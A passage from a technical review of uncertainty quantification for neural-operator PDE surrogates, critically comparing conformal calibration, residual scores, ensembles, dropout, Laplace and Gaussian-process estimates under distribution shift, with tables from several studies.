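The ranking proof still applies. If the residuals of the calibration predictions and the new prediction are exchangeable, then

P(|r_new| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

Calibration inputs don't have to be solved, so the user can draw 10,000 of them, which reduces the standard deviation of the coverage to 0.3 percentage points at α = 0.1. But this guarantee limits how badly the prediction violates the equation, and an engineer usually wants to know how far it is from the true solution. The published tables obscure this difference by listing 95.4% for the residual method beside 82.2% for Monte Carlo dropout on Navier–Stokes. The first figure is the share of residuals within their bounds, and the second is the share of true values within an error band.

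For Darcy flow on the unit square, a small residual does limit the error, provided that the prediction has the correct zero pressure along the edge. Let e = û − u be the error. Subtracting the equation for u from the definition of the residual gives −∇ · (a∇e) = r. Multiplying by e and integrating over the square gives

∫ a |∇e|² = ∫ r e ≤ ‖r‖ ‖e‖

A function that is zero along the edge of the unit square also satisfies ∫ |∇e|² ≥ 2π² ‖e‖². If a_min is the lowest permeability, it follows that

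‖û − u‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / (2π² a_min)

A residual of size 0.2 limits the error to about 0.01 when a_min = 1, but allows an error of about 1 when a_min = 0.01. The second problem is ill-conditioned, meaning a small violation of the equation can correspond to a large error in the solution. Something similar happens in chaotic flows, where a small early violation can grow exponentially over time.

Boundary conditions matter just as much. In the numerical example above, adding 0.1 to all five pressures is a 10% error, but the residual stays at zero because the equation contains only differences in pressure. An error of only 0.1% at a single point produced a residual of 0.4. Gopakumar and colleagues left boundary conditions out of their main tests, but they show in an appendix that the violation of a boundary condition can be used as a separate score.

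They also left out the initial condition because the network receives it as an input. But a field of zeros exactly satisfies the wave equation and the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, so a network that ignored its input and always returned zeros would have residuals of zero. A check on such problems should also test whether the predicted motion starts from the given initial state.

The equation itself may be wrong. If the rock has a fracture that the permeability field omits, a prediction with zero residual solves the wrong problem. The discretized equation also differs from the exact one. In the wave example, the solver's solution had residuals of about 10⁻³, the same order as the network's, because the residual calculation used coarser time steps than the solver. Gopakumar and colleagues suggest computing the residual of one solved example to see how small a residual can reasonably be.

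In a second test on the wave equation, with inputs from a different distribution, the network's mean squared error was about 140 times as large as before, yet 95.4% of the residuals were within their bounds. Calibration with solved examples also kept its coverage, which suggests that the researchers recalibrated both methods on the new inputs. Recalibrating on residuals takes little compute, but the resulting coverage doesn't show that the predictions have become much worse.

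For a problem like Darcy flow, the inequality above could convert a joint bound on the residual into a bound on the error, with an added allowance for the discretization. Gopakumar and colleagues do not attempt a conversion. They describe the general problem as challenging because it requires finding every field whose residual lies within the bounds.

### Using the residual to shape the band

Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, keeps the error band around the prediction and uses the residual only to decide where it should be wide. The score at a point is

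|u(x) − û(x)| / (1 + λ|r(x)|)

and the band is û(x) ± q(1 + λ|r(x)|), where the user chooses λ. Because the score contains the true value u, this method still needs solved calibration examples, and Chin used 200. In return, the guarantee covers the true solution, and measured coverage was between 90% and 91% on four two-dimensional problems with a target of 90%.

The residual predicted the error poorly in these tests. Their correlation was 0.28 on Darcy flow, about zero for a bending beam and negative for heat conduction. On Darcy flow, the band was on average 4% wider at λ = 1 and 31% wider at λ = 5 than a constant-width band with the same coverage.

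Variation in the band's width helps only if the band is wider where the error is larger, but Chin judges the method mainly by how much the width varies across the field. The width varied most for heat conduction, where the correlation was negative, so the band tended to be widest where the error was small. For the beam, the width was nearly constant. Chin attributes this to the lack of correlation between residual and error, but in Chin's formula the variation in width depends only on λ and the sizes of the residuals, so it would have been just as small with a perfect correlation.

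### Calibrating on approximate examples

Some calibration examples take far more computation than one solver run. Suppose an engineer knows only that the load on a part lies between two limits at each point, and wants the range of possible deflections. Finding the lowest and highest deflection means solving two optimisation problems, each with many solver runs. A network can learn to predict both ends of the range directly, but training and calibrating it requires examples with known ranges.

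*Trustworthy Direct Interval Propagation via Conformal Prediction in Neural Network Surrogates* (Faza, Hallez and Moens, 2026) constructs approximate ranges from ordinary solved examples and calibrates on those ranges. Calibration shifts both ends of the predicted range equally, as for Quantile-DeepONet, but the score measures how far the true range extends beyond the predicted one.

They tested three versions of a DeepONet on a one-dimensional Poisson problem. The naive version doubles the inputs and outputs to hold a lower and an upper limit. The other two use CROWN, a method that computes bounds on a network's output layer by layer. One trains on the ends of each range and the other, Mid-CROWN, on the midpoint. With 250 calibration examples and a target of 95%, the average share of the true range inside the predicted one was:

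| Network | Before calibration | After calibration on approximate ranges | After calibration on true ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 33% | 97% | 99% |
| CROWN | 5% | 95% | 98% |
| Mid-CROWN | 82% | 48% | 99% |

Calibration on approximate ranges made Mid-CROWN much worse. The approximate ranges were too narrow, so the network's predictions looked wider than necessary and calibration shrank them. Coverage fell from 91% with 25 of these examples to 48% with 250. The other two networks reached the target only because their calibrated ranges averaged 7 times the true width for the naive version and 31 times for CROWN.

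Faza and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the distribution of the constructed ranges. It holds for true ranges only to the extent that the constructed and true ranges agree, and checking this requires some true ranges.

### Making a small budget go further

If a user can afford some solved examples, one way to save is to choose a raw uncertainty estimate that, unlike UQNO's, needs none of its own. Wang, Gang and Deng (2026), in *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations*, train two networks on the full training set. The first learns from the solver's outputs, and the second from the same outputs with a little random noise added. The raw estimate at each point is the difference between their predictions,

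d(x) = |û(x) − û_noisy(x)|

on the theory that a prediction is less reliable where slightly corrupted training data would have changed it. The guarantee is simultaneous coverage, so a single point where the two networks happen to agree could make a field's score enormous. The method therefore averages d over squares of 15 by 15 grid points and never lets it fall below a small floor.

The experiment had a fixed budget of 1,200 solved flows, with 800 for training, 200 for calibration and 200 for testing. UQNO had to split the 800 evenly between its predictor and its error estimator. Each prediction covered 40,960 values of vorticity, which measures local rotation. All the calibrated bands came close to their target coverage, but their average half-widths differed widely:

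| Raw estimate | 90% target | 96% target | 98% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean against noisy training | 3.29 | 3.79 | 4.17 |
| None (constant width) | 3.91 | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.05 | 4.40 | 4.56 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.88 | 8.53 | 10.29 |
| UQNO | 8.03 | 16.78 | 27.21 |

Wang and colleagues attribute UQNO's wide band to its divided training data, but the smoothing may matter more. Without smoothing, their own band at the 96% target widened from 3.79 to 83.6, about five times the width of UQNO's. They describe smoothing only for their own method, so the other estimates might have done much better if smoothed too.

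The advantage over a band of constant width is modest, at 16% for the 90% target and 4% for the 98% target. It also varies from one training run to the next. Retraining the noisy network at the same noise level for a sensitivity test gave a half-width of 3.41 at the 96% target, instead of 3.79.

It is also unclear whether the noise contributes anything. Raising it from 1% to 20% of the outputs' standard deviation changed the width, but with no consistent trend. Two networks trained on identical clean data would still disagree if they started from different random weights. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so the method may be working as a smoothed ensemble of two networks.

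### Learning the uncertainty from held-out data

Held-out examples can also be used during training. Brito (2026), in *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates*, adds adjustable random noise to a network's output or internal values. The network's weights and one part of the noise are fitted on the training set, while the other part is fitted on a separate held-out set, with an update after every fifth training step. If this second part were also fitted on the training set, it would tend to shrink towards zero, because the network fits those examples better without it. Errors on the held-out examples are larger, so the updates increase the noise until the predicted spread matches those errors.

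Brito measures the result by calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual coverage for intervals from 10% to 90%. On a one-dimensional problem with all data visible, the method's error was 6 percentage points, compared with 37 for Monte Carlo dropout and 29 for an ensemble of three. The method had the lowest calibration error in all eight settings, which varied the number of training examples and the visible share of each field. It ranked first in only two of the eight by negative log-likelihood, which also rewards accurate predictions.

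The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Brito kept the dropout rate at 10% throughout and does not describe using the held-out examples to rescale the other two estimates.

This procedure gives no coverage guarantee. The held-out examples influenced the noise, so they are no longer exchangeable with new inputs and the ranking argument does not apply. The effect on calibration seems small in practice, since the calibration errors on held-out and test data were close. A guarantee would require another set of examples not used in training.

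The method may not save solver runs either. In a test on car bodies, Brito used 30 examples for training and held out 50. Split conformal prediction could have calibrated a band on the same 50, with a guaranteed average coverage of 90%.

### What can two to ten points do?

An earlier experiment seems to suggest that a handful of held-out points is enough. Psaros, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning*, trained a DeepONet on 1,000 Darcy examples, then used it to reconstruct the permeability and pressure of a new piece of rock from 20 noisy measurements of one and 10 of the other. Correcting the uncertainty estimate with another 2 to 10 noisy measurements halved the calibration error in some cases.

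Psaros and colleagues tried three corrections. The simplest multiplies every predicted variance by the same factor. The second adjusts the predicted probabilities to match the observed frequencies, and the third replaces the assumed Gaussian shape of the errors with the shape seen in the held-out data. All three apply the same correction everywhere, and the researchers warn that this can make some predictions worse. In a simpler test on a one-dimensional function, reusing the training data for the correction typically increased the calibration error, so even these modest corrections need separate data.

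Halving the calibration error is a much weaker result than a coverage guarantee. If intervals that should contain 95% of the values contain only 75%, halving the gap raises coverage to 85%, which is still too low. The improvement was also observed only on particular tests and doesn't bound the error on the next one. Split conformal prediction needs at least nine examples to give a guarantee for new fields at α = 0.1, and ten measurements from the same piece of rock count as only one example.

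## Does the uncertainty grow when the input is unfamiliar?

Calibration fixes one multiplier for all later inputs, so the band can widen on an unfamiliar input only if the raw uncertainty estimate s(x) grows there. If s(x) grew in step with the error, the band might still be wide enough, and a user could treat a large s(x) as a warning. Mouli and colleagues tested whether s(x) grows with the error on unfamiliar inputs.

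### Networks outside their training range

Their simplest problem was the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x². They trained Fourier neural operators on 400 solutions with diffusivity k between 1 and 5, then tested them on solutions with k between 5 and 6, 6 and 7, and 7 and 8. In the last range, the typical error of a ten-member ensemble was about 25 times its error on familiar inputs.

To judge the uncertainty estimates, they used a score called n-MeRCI (normalised mean rescaled confidence interval):

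n-MeRCI = (average of τ s − average error) / (largest error − average error)

Here τ is the multiplier that makes the band τ s cover 95% of the test errors. If s is exactly proportional to the error everywhere, τ s equals the error, and the score is 0. A band of constant width does much worse. For example, for errors spread evenly from 0.01 to 1.00, it needs a half-width of 0.95 and scores 0.90.

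On familiar diffusivities, all five methods scored between 0.05 and 0.18. For diffusivities between 5 and 6, just outside the training range, the ensemble scored 0.02 and DiverseNO, the network with several output heads, scored 0.05. A last-layer Laplace approximation rose to 0.86, Monte Carlo dropout to 0.90, and a network trained to predict its own variance to 1.17, so these three estimates were about as informative as a constant, or worse. In the text, Mouli and colleagues summarise the heat results as 0.05 for the ensemble against 0.8 for the others.

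They repeated the test on other equations. In the porous medium equation, the diffusivity is a power of the solution. The Stefan problem describes a melting front, and linear advection carries a sharp step along at constant speed. The scores at the largest shift in each test were:

| Problem, with training and test range | Growth in DiverseNO's error | Laplace | Predicted variance | Dropout | Ensemble | DiverseNO |
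|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, diffusivity 1–5 to 7–8 | 28× | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Porous medium, exponent 2–3 to 5–6 | 57× | 0.69 | 1.52 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Stefan, front value 0.60–0.65 to 0.50–0.55 | 16× | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Advection, speed 1–2 to 3–3.5 | 9× | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Advection, step position 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.40 | 137× | 0.87 | Not tested | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
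| Darcy flow, permeability 3–4 to 5–6 | 86× | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The ensemble's advantage shrinks on the harder problems. Its score varied a good deal between repetitions on the Stefan problem, and the network that predicts its own variance did slightly better on advection with a changed speed. DiverseNO had the best or joint best score in every row. Mouli and colleagues report that it improved on the methods that need less computation by 2 to 70 times for the first three equations. The low end of that range is too high, because on the porous medium equation with exponents between 1 and 2, DiverseNO scored 0.21 and the variance-predicting network scored 0.26, an improvement of about 1.2 times.

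In the Darcy test, most networks made their largest errors near the centre of the square, where the pressure is highest. DiverseNO's uncertainty estimate was also largest around the centre. The weaker estimates did not match this pattern, as the Laplace estimate was nearly uniform over the square and the dropout estimate was largest near the edge.

### Right places, wrong size

Mouli and colleagues attribute the result to differences among the ensemble's models, which show in the output only on unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments with DiverseNO support this explanation. Without the penalty that pushes its heads to differ, DiverseNO scored far worse than the ensemble, and the gap closed as they strengthened the penalty.

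A small calculation shows why disagreement can mark the right places. Suppose that, on an unfamiliar input, every member makes an error of the same shape g(x) but of a different size c_m:

prediction of member m = u(x) + c_m g(x)

The error of the mean prediction is then g(x) times the average of the c_m, and the spread is |g(x)| times their standard deviation. Error and spread are large in the same places, and n-MeRCI is exactly 0, but the ratio of error to spread can be anything. If the c_m are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the error is about 12 times the spread.

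n-MeRCI cannot detect this, because it takes τ from the errors on the shifted test inputs. A user who meets an unfamiliar input does not have those errors. On the Stefan problem with front values between 0.55 and 0.60, the ensemble and DiverseNO both scored 0.14. Their negative log-likelihoods, which depend on the size of s(x) as well as its pattern, were −5,200 and +12,000. Lower is better, so DiverseNO's estimate had the right pattern but was far too small in places.

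The size of the ensemble's uncertainty was not reliable either. On the heat equation, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.13 on familiar inputs to 0.37 at the largest shift, although the true solution still lay within three standard deviations of the ensemble's prediction in the published example.

Mouli and colleagues also put the estimates to use. The total heat or mass in these problems is known in advance, so they corrected each prediction to match it, with the largest corrections where the variance was largest:

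corrected = û − Σ Gᵀ (G Σ Gᵀ)⁻¹ (G û − b)

Σ holds the variances, G adds up the field, and b is the correct total. On the heat equation, this helped every method, and it helped DiverseNO most, reducing its mean squared error 1.4-fold. On the porous medium equation at the smallest shift, it increased the variance-predicting network's error by 1,300%. This network's n-MeRCI was close to DiverseNO's on the same test, so a fairly good score does not make an estimate safe to act on. At the largest shifts on the porous medium and Stefan problems, errors stayed high for all methods.

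### One input at a time

All ten members of that ensemble learned from the same 400 examples and differed only in their starting weights. Yen and colleagues examined what such an ensemble misses. If D is the training set, the variance of a prediction has two parts:

Var(û) = average over D of Var(û | D) + variance over D of E(û | D)

The first part comes from the starting weights and other randomness in training, and the second from which examples happened to be in the training set. An ensemble trained on one set doesn't capture the second part, so if the two parts are equal, its spread is too small by a factor of √2.

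Yen and colleagues measured the effect on a problem with an exact answer, the map from a polynomial u to 0.5 u′ + 2u². For each network design and output grid, they generated 50 training sets of 250 functions and trained 15 networks on each set. They reused the same 15 sets of starting weights each time, so differences between training sets could not come from the starting weights. For every test function, they compared the error level that 80% of a training set's 15 networks stayed below with the corresponding level for all 750 networks.

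One training set was usually enough to estimate the error averaged over all test functions. On output grids of 75 points or more, most ensembles came within 10% of the correct level. The estimates were less reliable for individual functions. The table gives the share of test functions for which the estimate was off by more than 10% or 30% on a grid of 125 points. The average errors are from the full grid of 150 points. The kernel neural operator replaces the Fourier step with a learned integral.

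| Network | Average error | Off by more than 10% | Off by more than 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 12.3% | 64.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepONet with a polynomial trunk | 6.3% | 64.5% | 15.4% |
| Kernel neural operator | 1.8% | 44.5% | 2.1% |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.7% | 11.1% | 0.3% |

Yen and colleagues point out that this may not matter much for an accurate network. If the network's error is 0.7%, misjudging that error by 10% is a difference of 0.07 percentage points, whereas misjudging the DeepONet's error by 30% is a difference of nearly 4 points.

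Ensembles did better on a second problem, the Allen–Cahn equation for separating mixtures. On coarse grids, usually fewer than one in ten test functions were off by more than 10%, but this share rose on finer grids. For one test function on the finest grid, some DeepONet ensembles put the 80% level far below 25%, although the correct value was much higher.

These results do not contradict Mouli and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Yen and colleagues compared distributions of true errors, which they could compute because they knew the solutions. They did not test whether the members disagree more where the error is larger. They also drew their test functions from the training distribution. The result is troubling because the estimates for single inputs were unreliable even without a distribution shift.

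The heat experiment could hardly have revealed this problem. Its inputs were single numbers, and 400 random diffusivities between 1 and 5 lie about 0.01 apart, so a second random sample would have given almost the same training set. When the inputs are random fields, the gaps between them are much larger and fall in different places in each sample.

### New shapes

Two studies from 2026 changed the geometry instead of a coefficient. Song and colleagues describe their 100 test cars as out-of-distribution, but these come from the same collection of 889 simulated shapes as the training cars. The only difference described is that the network had not seen them, which is true of any test set. On these cars, the error bands from a method that adds noise to the input covered only 55% of the points, less than those from dropout or from their own method. They did not test an ensemble or a Laplace approximation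 on the cars.

Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues ranked the test shapes by unfamiliarity. They treated each shape as a cloud of points and measured its maximum mean discrepancy from the training shapes. This distance is small when points from two clouds are as close to each other as to points in their own cloud. They then split each test set into quarters, from nearest to farthest. Errors in the farthest quarter, which is still part of the ordinary test set, were mostly 1.3 to 1.7 times those in the nearest quarter.

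They report that the negative log-likelihood of their Gaussian-process method, REEF-GP, hardly changed with distance, and take this as a sign of robustness. But a good estimate should not keep this score constant. At a point with error e, the score is

½ log(2π s²) + e² / (2s²)

If the uncertainty s grows by the same factor r as the error e, the second term stays the same and the score rises by log r. Each cell in the following table gives log r, computed from the growth in relative error between the nearest and farthest quarters, followed by the observed rise. Log r only roughly approximates the expected rise, because errors do not grow evenly across a field.

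| Method | Block with a hole | Aerofoils | Pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.27; −0.03 | 0.43; 0.41 | 0.46; 0.47 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.26; 1.72 | 0.34; 0.27 | 0.44; 0.34 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.25; 0.50 | 0.38; 0.69 | 0.43; 0.15 |
| REEF-GP | 0.25; 0.24 | 0.38; 0.20 | 0.43; 0.15 |

The ensemble matches the yardstick closely on aerofoils and pipes. REEF-GP matches it on the block with a hole, but its rise on pipes is suspiciously small. An s(x) that never changed, and was about twice too large on the nearest pipes, would give the same rise of 0.15. REEF-GP's score on pipes was also more than one unit worse than the ensemble's in every quarter, which is consistent with an s(x) that was too large even on the nearest pipes.

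Cars were harder. The ensemble's error grew from 5.8% to 9.8%, which accounts for only 0.52 of the 1.68 rise in its score. The score rose further because the ensemble's spread did not grow in proportion to its error. For the method that adds noise to the input, the larger error accounts for only 0.48 of a 14.8 rise.

### An estimate that falls

*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change, though its surrogate is not a neural operator. The surrogate predicts velocities in a small box of simulated molecules inside a larger flow. An autoencoder compresses the velocity field, and a recurrent network steps the compressed field forward in time. The training data came from the swirling wake behind a cylinder.

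They tested three kinds of unfamiliar input: a part of the same wake far from the training region, Couette flow (a steady flow whose speed rises evenly between two plates), and random noise. Their measure was AUROC, here the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evidential deep learning, one of the five methods, trains a network to output its own uncertainty in a single pass. For the autoencoder alone, the results were:

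| Estimate | Same wake, new region | Couette flow | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process on features | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

An AUROC of 0.004 is far worse than chance. The Laplace estimate was almost always lower on Couette flow, which the network had never seen, than on the wake it had trained on. (The text of the paper gives 0.04, which changes nothing.)

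Several settings affect this ranking. Ebert and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's kernel by searching for settings that separated the unfamiliar datasets from the familiar one, so its near-perfect scores partly reflect that search. They set the dropout rate to 0.001 because higher rates hurt accuracy, but such weak noise can produce little spread. The Laplace approximation covered at most 30 weights of the last layer.

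The ensemble did much worse once the recurrent network was attached, with AUROC falling to 0.541 in the new region and 0.574 on Couette flow. The recurrent networks were all trained on the output of the same autoencoder, but the ensemble paired them with other autoencoders. Ebert and colleagues think these mismatched pairs caused the drop. If so, the members probably disagreed on familiar inputs too, and disagreement signals an unfamiliar input only if it is small on familiar ones.

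The test also measures whether an uncertainty estimate responds to a change of input rather than to an error in the prediction. The Gaussian process assigned higher uncertainty to Couette flow than to pure noise, although Couette flow is simple and a surrogate may well predict it correctly. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that the method can flag inputs on which the network generalises well.

### Bayes' theorem does not promise a rise

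It is tempting to blame the failures of dropout and Laplace on crude approximation, and to expect that an exact Bayesian calculation would give high uncertainty far from the data. It need not. The Gaussian-process formula for the variance at a new point z starts from the prior variance k(z, z) and subtracts whatever the data have taught. The subtracted term is never negative, so

s(z)² ≤ k(z, z)

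Far from the training data, little is subtracted from the prior uncertainty, so the uncertainty returns to its prior value. If that value is small, the uncertainty is small even for very unfamiliar inputs.

Even in a network with one weight, uncertainty can be zero far from the data. Let f(a) = w · max(0, a), a single unit with the common ReLU activation, and give w a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the only observation is at a = 1, with noise variance 0.01. The exact posterior variance of w is 1/(1 + 100), so its standard deviation is about 0.1. At a = 10, the standard deviation of f(a) is about 10 × 0.1 = 1. At a = −10, which is about equally far from the data, it is 0 because the unit outputs 0 for every possible w. If the true function were |a|, the prediction at −10 would be wrong by 10, with no uncertainty.

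The prior that matters is therefore the one over functions, which follows from the network's design and the prior over its weights. People rarely choose either with the prior over functions in mind. Mouli and colleagues, for example, describe Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior of equal variance for every weight, a common and convenient choice. They warn that uncertainty about the weights does not necessarily become uncertainty about the output, and that the assumed model of the data is likely to be wrong. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues cite a result by Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan that, in function spaces, a slightly wrong prior can lead to a confident but incorrect answer, even with more data.

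This may explain the 0.004. A last-layer Laplace approximation computes the variance as h Σ hᵀ, where h is the vector of features and Σ is the covariance of the last layer's weights. An input that produces weak features therefore gets a small variance whether or not the network has seen anything like it, and a smooth, steady flow may produce weak features.

How the members of an ensemble behave away from the training data also depends on their design and random starting weights. Ten copies of the one-weight network above would all predict 0 at a = −10, so their spread there would be zero. Ensembles have given good results for particular networks on particular problems, but no theorem guarantees the same elsewhere.

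### Distance, and how a network can lose it

Distance-aware Gaussian processes replace this accidental prior with one the designer chooses. The kernel has the same prior variance everywhere, and the similarity it assigns to two inputs falls with the distance between them. The uncertainty must therefore rise as an input moves away from the stored examples, up to the prior variance k(z, z). This is a good argument for the method if uncertainty should measure how unlike the training data an input is, since the other methods don't guarantee that it will.

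The weakness is that the kernel usually measures distance between features. The guarantee carries over to inputs only if the network keeps different inputs apart, for example if for some constant c > 0

‖h(a) − h(a′)‖ ≥ c ‖a − a′‖

Training does not reward this. A network that treats two inputs as equivalent for its task may give them the same features, which is known as feature collapse. For example, if a Darcy network first divides each permeability field by its average, a field and a copy with tripled values have identical features. If the original field is a stored example, the Gaussian process gives almost no uncertainty for the copy. The copy's true pressure is a third of the original's, so the prediction is 200% too high.

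Some designs prevent collapse. If a layer computes h(a) = a + g(a), and g never stretches a distance by more than a factor L < 1, then two inputs stay at least (1 − L) times their original distance apart. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit on g by restricting the size of the layer's weights during training. REEF-GP applies it only to two small networks that take the frozen operator's features as input, one that feeds the kernel and one that predicts the noise. If the frozen operator has merged two inputs, these networks cannot separate them. REEF-GP's kernel also compares positions and, if there is one, the input function, so it can still distinguish some of the merged inputs. Car shapes have no separate input function, so a new shape can be detected only through the positions or the features.

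Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues found a form of collapse in an older method that stores features and compares each new point with its nearest neighbours. Points close together in space often had nearly identical features, which made the computation unstable. Adding the coordinates to the features made the method usable, but it still performed poorly. Its negative log-likelihood on aerofoils was 17.4 in the nearest quarter and 24.1 in the farthest, compared with −3.6 and −3.4 for REEF-GP. However, the team had limited the method to eight neighbours to save time, and it was not designed for neural operators.

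A good detection score for a Gaussian-process head also does not prove that the head detected unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the training data. NVIDIA's warning that the learned noise term may be responsible applies here. That term is an ordinary network output, and nothing in its design makes it grow far from the data.

### How far the tests went

Deep ensembles have the broadest evidence behind them. Their spread followed the pattern of the error under most of the coefficient shifts, and it grew roughly in proportion to the error on new aerofoils and pipes, though not on cars. In one study by its developers, DiverseNO matched or beat deep ensembles at locating the regions with large errors. REEF-GP has been stable only across the mild variation within an ordinary test set. Dropout and Laplace approximations failed under nearly every larger shift in these studies.

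The coefficient shifts were simple, though they increased errors by up to 137-fold. The input was a constant in five of the six tests in the first table and a step that moved in the sixth. For constant permeability k, the Darcy pressure is a fixed field divided by k. If the published errors are in the equation's own units, the ensemble's relative error on the Darcy problem rose from roughly 0.05% to 8%.

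None of these studies tested the estimates on a shift like Jha's, where the input is a whole random field and the error exceeds 100%. None tested an ensemble with varied training sets under a shift, although Yen and colleagues' results suggest it would help. There is also little evidence on whether the uncertainty is larger for the unfamiliar inputs with larger errors. n-MeRCI was not designed to isolate this, and Ebert and colleagues report their correlations between uncertainty and error only in a code repository.

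We can roughly estimate from Jha's figures how an ensemble would behave. On the most shifted Poisson test, the three networks had average errors of 187%, 203% and 136%. If all three predicted the correct temperature pattern but scaled it too high, their predictions would be 2.87, 3.03 and 2.36 times the true field. Their mean would be off by 175% of the true temperature, but their spread would be only 29%, about six times too small for an error band. On familiar inputs, though, the same networks had errors of about 1%, so they can't have disagreed by much more than that, and a rise to 29% would be easy to notice.

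## When does the coverage guarantee fail?

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, over new fields that are exchangeable with the calibration fields. Average coverage can meet its target while the band covers far too little on one kind of flow or rock. If the input distribution changes after calibration, even average coverage may miss the target.

### A correct average and a badly covered group

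Farhad, Ekra and colleagues, in *Stratified Conformal Prediction for Neural Fluid Surrogates*, tested calibration by group on a Fourier neural operator, using two standard flows, one in a square cavity with a sliding lid and one past a cylinder. The first group has Reynolds numbers below 1,000, the second has Reynolds numbers above 1,000, and the third has a fixed Reynolds number but varying boundary conditions. The Reynolds number measures a fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity, and flows tend to be smooth (laminar) when it is low and turbulent when it is high.

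They set a threshold on the PDE residual with a target of 90%, first for all flows together and then for each group. "Coverage" in this table is the share of predictions whose residual stays below the threshold:

| Flow | Group | Calibration fields | Coverage, one threshold for all | Change to group's own threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity | Reynolds number below 1,000 | 235 | 100% | −89% | 89.7% |
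| Cavity | Varied boundary conditions | 348 | 68.1% | +5% | 90.4% |
| Cavity | Reynolds number above 1,000 | 417 | 100% | −86% | 89.5% |
| Cylinder | Reynolds number below 1,000 | 285 | 100% | −99.7% | 87.6% |
| Cylinder | Varied boundary conditions | 1,425 | 85.8% | +5% | 89.8% |
| Cylinder | Reynolds number above 1,000 | 290 | 100% | −99.7% | 92.0% |

The single threshold covers 88.6% of all cavity test flows and 89.9% of all cylinder test flows. Nearly a third of the cavity flows with varied boundary conditions exceed it, but checking only the overall coverage would suggest that calibration had worked.

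The table does not support the abstract's claim that a single threshold is too loose for laminar flow and too tight for turbulent flow. Both Reynolds-number groups had 100% coverage, and their own thresholds were similar. Almost all the benefit came from separating the flows with varied boundary conditions.

In another test, Farhad and colleagues merged the flows with varied boundary conditions and the cavity flows at low Reynolds numbers into one group. Coverage was uneven within the merged group, although the overall rate of 87.9% looks acceptable. Every flow at a low Reynolds number had already passed a stricter threshold, so only about 81% of the flows with varied boundary conditions can have passed the merged group's threshold. Calibration by group helps only if the groups separate inputs with small scores from inputs with large ones.

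They also calibrated bands on the true velocity errors, with a fraction-of-field guarantee for 95% of the points. Coverage was between 89% and 93% in all six groups. In the cavity, the bands for the two Reynolds-number groups were about a third as wide as a uniform band for all flows, while the band for varied boundary conditions was 23% wider. A second change, widening the bands where the fluid rotates more strongly, caused part of the narrowing.

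Each group needs its own calibration examples, so three groups with 99 fields each take 297 solved fields. Even with 285 calibration fields for slow cylinder flows, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points because the calibration and test sets are both finite. The gap between the 87.6% in the table and the target is therefore consistent with chance.

Rare groups are harder to calibrate. If one input in 20 belongs to a group, a random calibration set of 99 contains about five inputs from that group, too few for a finite band at α = 0.1. The user can often tell the group from the input and can then solve extra examples from that group only. The user must fix the groups before seeing the calibration errors, because choosing them afterwards invalidates the ranking argument.

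### A band that widens and still misses

Suppose calibration has set the multiplier to 2. At one point in a familiar field, both the error and the raw uncertainty estimate are 0.01, so the band of ±0.02 contains the true value. On an unfamiliar input, the error grows tenfold to 0.10 and the raw estimate threefold to 0.03. The band widens to ±0.06, but the true value lies 0.04 outside it.

The error has grown tenfold but the raw estimate only threefold, so their ratio has grown by a factor of 10/3. The band now covers only the points where this ratio used to be below 0.6. If the ratios were Gaussian with the correct scale, coverage would fall from 95% to 45%. It would fall to 16% if the raw estimate had not grown at all, and stay at 95% if the estimate had also grown tenfold.

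Errors do grow this much in practice. In *Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs with fast training*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate to predict ten later snapshots of a swirling fluid from ten earlier ones. Its error was about 2.5% at the last snapshot but 29% on the next stretch of the same flows, even though it received correct snapshots as input.

A user cannot tell from the band alone that the coverage guarantee has failed. Prakash and Klasky (2026), in *Structure-preserving variational neural fields*, point out that standard conformal prediction has no built-in way to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that a user needs a separate measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

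### How much coverage can a shift remove?

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. "The band covers this field" is an event. If the new field is independent of the calibration set, it follows that

P(covered) ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(calibration distribution, test distribution)

If 5% of the inputs in use come from an unknown source and the rest are ordinary, the distance is at most 0.05. A band calibrated for 90% coverage then still covers at least 85% on average, however strange the new inputs are. If the distance is 0.9 or more, the bound guarantees nothing.

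Computing the distance requires knowing both distributions, and for functions it often takes its largest possible value, 1. In *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026) prove that this happens for the heat equation with a common type of random starting temperature: the distance between the distributions of the temperature field at two different times is 1, however close the times are. The field is a sum of infinitely many waves with random strengths, and the equation damps each wave at its own known rate. Together the waves determine exactly how much time has passed, even though any single wave gives little information about it.

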